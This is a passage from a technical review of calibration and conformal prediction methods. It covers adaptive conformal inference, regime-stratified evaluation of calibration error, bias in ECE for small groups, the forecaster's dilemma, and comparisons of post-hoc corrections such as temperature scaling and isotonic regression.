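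If the working rate falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits the sum of the deviations. Over T days, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary designed to defeat the method. But with γ = 0.005 and a starting rate of 0.1, the limit after 1,000 days is 18 percentage points. It falls to 1.8 points only after 10,000 days, or about 40 years of trading.

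#### How the guarantee allows runs of misses

The guarantee limits the total number of misses but not when they occur. With these settings, the total never exceeds the expected number by more than 21, but those extra misses can all occur in one run. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, ACI can miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. After 200 days without a miss, the working rate has risen to 0.2, and the longest possible run is 45. If a crisis follows a quiet period, the intervals are therefore narrower when it begins. Such long runs are extreme, because each new error would have to exceed an increasingly wide interval, but the guarantee does not exclude them.

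Useless intervals can also meet the guarantee of long-run coverage. For example, intervals that contain every number for 90 days and none for the next 10, in a repeating cycle, have 90% coverage in the long run. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for such methods, warns that long-run calibration does not imply coverage in every local window.

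In practice, ACI did much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90%, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. For four of the stocks, chosen because intervals with a fixed miss rate clearly failed, ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but ACI did not. However, a 500-day window covers about two years of trading, so it can hide a short failure. If the intervals missed on half the days in a month of 20 trading days, coverage over the window would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, little more than the 1.3 points it typically moves by chance.

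A larger step makes ACI react faster but makes the intervals less stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even with exactly 90% coverage every day, the number of misses in 10,000 days varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the total closer to 1,000 than chance would has to widen or narrow its intervals in response to random variation, which moves coverage away from 90% on individual days.

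Gui and colleagues prove that if the allowed deviation in the long-run miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet that limit and still be about as accurate from day to day as split conformal prediction when the data are stable. Meeting a limit that shrinks faster makes a method less accurate from day to day on stable data. ACI with a fixed step meets a limit that shrinks as 1/T, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data are stable. Gui and colleagues propose running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when needed to stay within the long-run limit.

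### Methods for shorter periods

Running several copies of ACI with different step sizes, and giving more weight to those that have recently done well, can improve coverage over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops this method, DtACI, and derives bounds on its short-term error without knowing in advance how quickly the data change. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) applied DtACI to loss limits for three US funds, two of them over a period that included the COVID-19 crash. The one-sided limits were slightly more cautious in stressed periods.

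All these methods widen their intervals only after misses have occurred. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, instead uses the state of the market at the start of each day. His method adds a buffer to the forecast limit, set from a weighted distribution of past errors. The weight of an earlier day i on day t is

w_i = exp(−λ(t − i)) · exp(−‖z_i − z_t‖² / (2h²))

Here z contains the market's volatility over the previous 21 days and the average size of its moves over the previous five days. The first factor gives more weight to recent days, and λ sets how quickly that weight falls with age. The second gives more weight to days with similar market conditions, and h sets how similar they must be. If the market has just become volatile, errors from earlier volatile periods therefore count for more, even before the first breach.

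Schmitt tested 1% loss limits for the US stock market on 1,751 days from January 2018 to December 2024, a period that includes the COVID-19 crash. Besides a machine-learning forecast, he used two main types, historical simulation and GARCH. Historical simulation sets the limit from the past 500 days of losses, so it adapts slowly. GARCH updates its volatility estimate daily. The table compares ACI with two versions of Schmitt's method, the full one and one that weights days only by recency. The last column gives the average loss limit as a share of the portfolio, a measure of how much capital the bank would need.

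| Forecast and correction | Breaches, all days | Calmest fifth | Most volatile fifth | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, ACI | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| Historical simulation, recency | 0.86% | 0.85% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| Historical simulation, recency and market state | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% | 5.21% |
| GARCH, ACI | 1.14% | 2.85% | 0.29% | 3.30% |
| GARCH, recency | 0.86% | 2.28% | 0.57% | 3.25% |
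| GARCH, recency and market state | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.57% | 3.81% |

With historical simulation, adaptive conformal inference had more than twice the intended rate of breaches on the most volatile days. Weighting by market state brought the rate on those days below the target, but raised the limit by 14% on average. Part of the improvement may come from setting higher limits throughout, since the overall breach rate also fell well below 1%.

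The GARCH results show the opposite failure. ACI's overall breach rate of 1.14% looks close to ideal, but breaches were nearly three times as common as intended on the calmest days and rare on the most volatile ones. Breaches on calm days are probably less costly because the losses tend to be smaller, but the chance of a breach still depended on volatility.

Each fifth of the data has only about 350 days, so the 2.29% rate represents eight breaches and the 0.86% rate represents three. Schmitt therefore repeated the test on 16 stock portfolios without changing the settings. With historical simulation, the average breach rate on the most volatile days was 1.64% for ACI, 1.21% with recency weights and 0.82% with both kinds of weight. The pattern is consistent, but the portfolios went through the same crises, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

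His method also gives up ACI's long-run guarantee. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) presents a method that keeps a similar guarantee while letting the calibration depend on the input. In the paper's simulations and tests on real data, the method achieved valid long-run coverage with narrower prediction sets than existing methods.

None of the corrections Schmitt tested could make up for a forecast that adapts too slowly. He used a regression to test whether past information predicts breaches. With historical simulation, the slow forecast, and a 1% limit, at most one of the 16 portfolios passed under any correction. With GARCH, 13 passed under ACI and 13 under each version of his method. Adding a buffer to the slow forecast changed how often breaches occurred, but they remained predictable.

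## How to evaluate by regime without being misled

Schmitt's breach rate of 2.29% on the most volatile days came from only eight breaches. Splitting an evaluation by regime can reveal errors that an overall average hides, but it leaves fewer cases in each part. The more parts an analyst checks, the more likely it is that one of them looks bad by chance. A procedure that guards against both problems has five steps:

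1. Before looking at any results, list the regimes to check and decide how large an error would matter in each.
2. Divide the labelled cases into three sets: one for fitting the correction, one for finding further regimes and one for confirming them.
3. For each regime, report the signed error, its 95% interval and the number of cases.
4. Report these figures before and after the correction, on the same cases.
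5. Repeat the check on new labelled cases after deployment.

The first two steps prevent an analyst from choosing a regime because its results look bad and then citing those results as evidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 50 regimes, each with 100 cases and a true rate of 0.7. The signed error in each regime has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the worst of the 50 will typically appear off by about 11 points. On 100 new cases from that regime, the gap would average less than 4 points. Regimes found by automatic search also need to be confirmed on new cases.

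The interval in the third step shows how uncertain a regime's calibration error is. If a model has a mean score of 0.75 in a regime of 200 cases and 140 of its answers are right, the signed error is −5 points, with an interval from −11.4 to +1.4. The model may be well calibrated there or badly overconfident, and reporting only that the error is "not significant" would hide the second possibility. Errors at high and low scores can also cancel out within a regime, so a calibration slope or curve is worth reporting for large regimes as well.

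Comparing results before and after correction takes relatively few cases, because each case serves as its own control. In the spam example, about 70 English messages would give an 80% chance of detecting that calibration had made their scores worse. Each regime must contain the same cases in both measurements. An analyst who re-sorts cases into score bins after the correction may be comparing different cases.

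Repeating the check after deployment matters because both the errors and the mix of regimes can change, but it also adds comparisons. Testing 50 regimes every month means 600 tests a year, and if nothing were wrong, about 30 of them would still raise a false alarm at the 5% level. New labels may also cover only some of the cases. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot use its labels to check whether the scores of rejected applicants were right. Where cases arrive in order, the analyst should also check whether errors cluster in time.

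### How many labelled cases a regime needs

The number of cases needed to detect a gap d between the mean score and the true rate p is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · p(1 − p) / d²

The value z₁ sets the false alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power. At a true rate of 0.7, detecting a 5-point gap requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 660 cases.

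With 50 perfectly calibrated regimes and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by testing each regime at the 0.1% level, which raises z₁ to 3.29.

| Gap to detect | Cases for one regime | Cases per regime for 50 regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 165 | 360 |
| 5 points | 660 | 1,430 |
| 2 points | 4,120 | 8,960 |

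Checking all 50 regimes for 5-point gaps therefore takes about 71,500 labelled cases. A random sample would have to be larger if some regimes are rare. For example, it would need 143,000 cases to include 1,430 from a regime that makes up 1% of the population. Sampling a fixed number of cases from each regime needs fewer labelled cases, and weighting the results by regime size then gives the overall figure.

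Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Using separate data for confirmation helps more, because if the first set of data points to three suspicious regimes, the analyst needs to allow for only three tests on the second set instead of 50.

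### Why ECE misleads in small regimes

Computing ECE within each regime seems natural, but its absolute values turn random gaps in either direction into positive errors. If a bin's true gap is e and its estimated gap has a standard error of σ, the expected absolute gap is about

σ · √(2/π) · exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding bias, because taking absolute values folds the distribution of the estimates around zero. When the true gap is zero, the formula reduces to 0.80σ.

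If a perfectly calibrated model scores 100 cases near 0.7 and we divide them into ten equal bins, each bin's observed rate has a standard error of √(0.21/10) = 0.145, so noise alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.116. If every bin had a real error of 5 points, the expected ECE would rise only to about 0.123, so 100 cases are almost useless for telling the two models apart. With 10,000 cases, noise would contribute only about 0.012.

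The bias makes small groups look worse calibrated than large ones. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs from Brazil, where light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. Calibration appeared worse for dark skin by ECE and similar measures. When the researchers cut the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned group, the differences disappeared.

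A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so the researchers repeated the analysis on simulated data with known probabilities. ECE again rose as the sample shrank, even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. Their study shows that the original comparison was unreliable, but not that the networks were equally well calibrated for both groups. If each test set held a fifth of the images, it contained only about 14 images of dark skin, far too few to settle the question.

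Recalibration makes comparisons of ECE between groups of different sizes even more likely to mislead. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives that ECE depends more strongly on sample size when a model is better calibrated. In simulations by Ricci Lara and colleagues, the effect faded as calibration got worse, because real errors outweighed the noise. Similarly, in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the average ECE of a poorly calibrated language model fell only from 0.263 with 50 cases to 0.240 with 500.

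In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known errors. Using ECE with fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. The signed error takes about 4,120 cases to detect a gap of 2 points because it averages over the whole regime instead of dividing it into bins, but it misses errors that cancel.

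Bias in ECE can also lead to the wrong choice of correction. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the correction that ranked best on each measure also ranked best under a detailed model of the true errors. The two matched for three classifiers with ordinary ECE, and for seven with a version they designed, which uses bins with equal numbers of cases and as many bins as possible while the observed rates keep rising from one bin to the next. For models that are already almost calibrated, a different estimator that subtracts the expected noise from each bin had less bias.

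Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more errors cancel within each bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a recalibrated ImageNet network whose calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large. So binned error can overstate the real error in a small regime and understate it in a large one.

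A proper score such as the Brier score avoids both problems because it is a plain average over cases and needs no bins. Berta and colleagues compare corrections by the change in this score, and an analyst can do the same within each regime. However, the score itself is not comparable between regimes, because a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.25 where every case has a true probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 where every case has a true probability of 0.95. A change in the score also does not show whether the remaining error is positive or negative, so the analyst still needs the signed error.

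### Regimes that depend on the outcome

Some ways of dividing cases give misleading results however much data there is. After a disaster, people often judge forecasters only on the cases in which the extreme event happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this practice rewards exaggeration.

In the simulation, each outcome is a signal plus random noise, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. A perfect forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. An "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the long-run mean of zero. An "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to it. The middle column shows their scores on only the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64.

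| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all cases | Average absolute error, outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.575 |

The extremist's error is almost four times the perfect forecaster's over all cases but the smallest on the extreme ones. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, and on average only a third of that comes from the signal. The rest is unpredictable noise. The perfect forecasts for these cases therefore average about 0.7 and look much too low, although they were the best possible given the available information.

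The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth over 106 quarters from 1985 to 2011. A model that let volatility change over time had a better average log score than a simpler one with constant volatility (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). When they kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model looked better, at 1.63 against 2.02. When they similarly selected high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

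The distortion is even more obvious for yes-or-no outcomes. Among patients who had a heart attack, the true rate is 1 by definition, so every score below 1 looks too low. Raising everyone's predicted risk could improve a model's results on these patients. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters can exaggerate without penalty if nobody checks their forecasts for days when the event did not happen.

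To avoid this, an analyst should define regimes only by what was known when the model made its prediction:

| Safe for checking calibration | Misleading for checking calibration |
|---|---|
| Days with dry soil | Days that turned out to be record-breaking |
| Patients with a previous heart attack | Patients who went on to have one |
| Questions about law | Questions the model got wrong |
| Cases with a score above 0.8 | Cases with a positive outcome |

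The share of record temperatures that were hotter than every member of a weather ensemble also depends on the outcome, because it counts only cases where a record occurred. Judged by that share alone, the EMOS correction would have looked like a clear success, although it made the forecasts overestimate how often records occur.

Analysts who care most about extremes can instead use a score that gives extra weight to high thresholds while still counting every case. One such score, in the last column of the simulation table, adds up squared probability errors only at thresholds above 1.64. Lower values are better, and the perfect forecaster again ranks first. But weighting does not solve the shortage of extreme events. In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores often had no more power than ordinary ones to identify the better forecast. If no outcome in the sample exceeds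 the threshold, the forecast that gives the least probability to extremes automatically gets the best score.

### When separate corrections do more harm than good

Finding an error in a regime does not mean that correcting the regime separately will help. A separate correction needs its own estimate of the error, and with few cases that estimate may be less accurate than no local correction at all. If a global correction leaves an error of b in a regime, its squared error there is b². A shift estimated from n cases in the regime removes the error on average but adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The separate correction is better only if

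n > p(1 − p) / b²

At a true rate of 0.7, a separate correction for a regime starts to help on average at 84 cases if the error is 5 points, and at 525 cases if it is 2 points. Detecting a 5-point error with 80% power takes about 660 cases. Between 84 and 660 cases, correcting a 5-point error separately would therefore help on average, but the analyst could not reliably show that the correction was needed.

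More flexible corrections need more data. Kumar and colleagues show that histogram binning, which estimates a separate rate for each of B bins, needs about B times as many cases as fitting a simple curve to reach a given accuracy. The curve has this advantage only if its shape suits the errors. The same trade-off applies when fitting a separate correction for each regime instead of one for all of them. The separate intervals for subgroups of Alzheimer's patients probably failed for lack of data.

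A compromise is to pool the estimates by moving each regime only part of the way from the global correction towards its own:

pooled estimate = w · regime estimate + (1 − w) · global estimate

w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true errors across regimes. The weight w rises with the number of cases, so the estimates for large regimes change little. For example, with 50 regimes of 40 labelled cases each, a true rate near 0.7 and τ = 4 points, w is 0.23. The last column shows the result for one unusual regime in which the global correction leaves an error of 20 points.

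| Correction | Typical error left, all regimes | Typical error left, unusual regime |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 4.0 points | 20 points |
| Separate for each regime | 7.2 points | 7 points |
| Pooled | 3.5 points | 15 points |

Pooling gives the best results overall and separate corrections the worst, but in the unusual regime separate corrections do better than pooling. Pooling treats most of that regime's large error as noise, so a report that showed only pooled estimates would hide the most serious failure. Correcting for multiple tests does not help, because with 40 cases the test at the 0.1% level would miss a 20-point error about 70% of the time.

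The analyst should therefore publish the unpooled estimates and their intervals next to the pooled ones, and collect new labels for the regimes that look worst. If only one regime needs confirmation, about 40 new cases give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point error.

Other ways of sharing information involve a similar choice. Sadatsafavi and colleagues remove folding bias by multiplying all the gaps along a calibration curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus noise would produce the observed average. This removed more bias than their other methods did, especially when the bias was large. But it assumes that the true errors follow the same pattern as the observed ones, so a real error at one score shrinks by the same proportion as noise at another.

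Local corrections can still work well when the method limits their flexibility. *Robust calibration with multidomain temperature scaling* describes a method that learns a function from the input to a temperature, using data pooled across domains. The method clearly outperformed a single temperature on three datasets that each covered several domains. A penalty can also limit flexibility, and Berta and colleagues attribute the success of structured matrix scaling to a penalty adapted to the number of cases and classes.

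### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression in four conditions

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compares a one-parameter correction with a more flexible one in four conditions within a single dataset. In the table, a slope below 1 means the corrected scores are too extreme, and a positive Brier change means the correction made the predictions worse.

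| Condition | Brier change, temperature scaling | Brier change, isotonic regression | Slope, temperature scaling | Slope, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The two corrections did not differ significantly in discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. The differences ranged from −0.016 to +0.014, and all four p-values were 0.9895 after Holm's adjustment for multiple tests. Identical values are normal with Holm's method. They imply that the smallest unadjusted p-value was about 0.25, so none of the differences would have been significant without the adjustment either. This result was likely from the start, because temperature scaling does not change the ranking of two-class scores and isotonic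 regression changes it only by creating ties.

The calibration results are more informative. Temperature scaling gave a slope closer to 1 than isotonic regression did in every condition, and isotonic regression made the Brier score worse in three of the four. Part of the difference in slopes may come from how the slope is calculated. Isotonic regression can return scores of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. If the software replaces these with very large numbers, a few wrong predictions can pull the slope towards zero. The Brier score is much less sensitive to such cases, so isotonic regression probably did at least some real harm. A likely cause is that it is the more flexible method and had too little data, since Virdee mentions that the calibration samples were limited.

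The study is weak evidence for preferring temperature scaling in general. It is a single-author preprint that does not name the dataset, the model or the registry that held its plan, and it gives no sample sizes or intervals for the slopes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' results on hate speech favoured isotonic regression instead.

Virdee calls the analysis pre-registered, but also reports rejecting pooled results after a first analysis hid the effect's opposite sign in C3. Virdee had therefore seen some results before deciding to rely on separate conditions. The pooled figures should still have shown harm. If the conditions were equally large, isotonic regression raised the Brier score by 0.03 on average, and C3 would have had to contain about 92% of the cases to cancel the harm in the other three.
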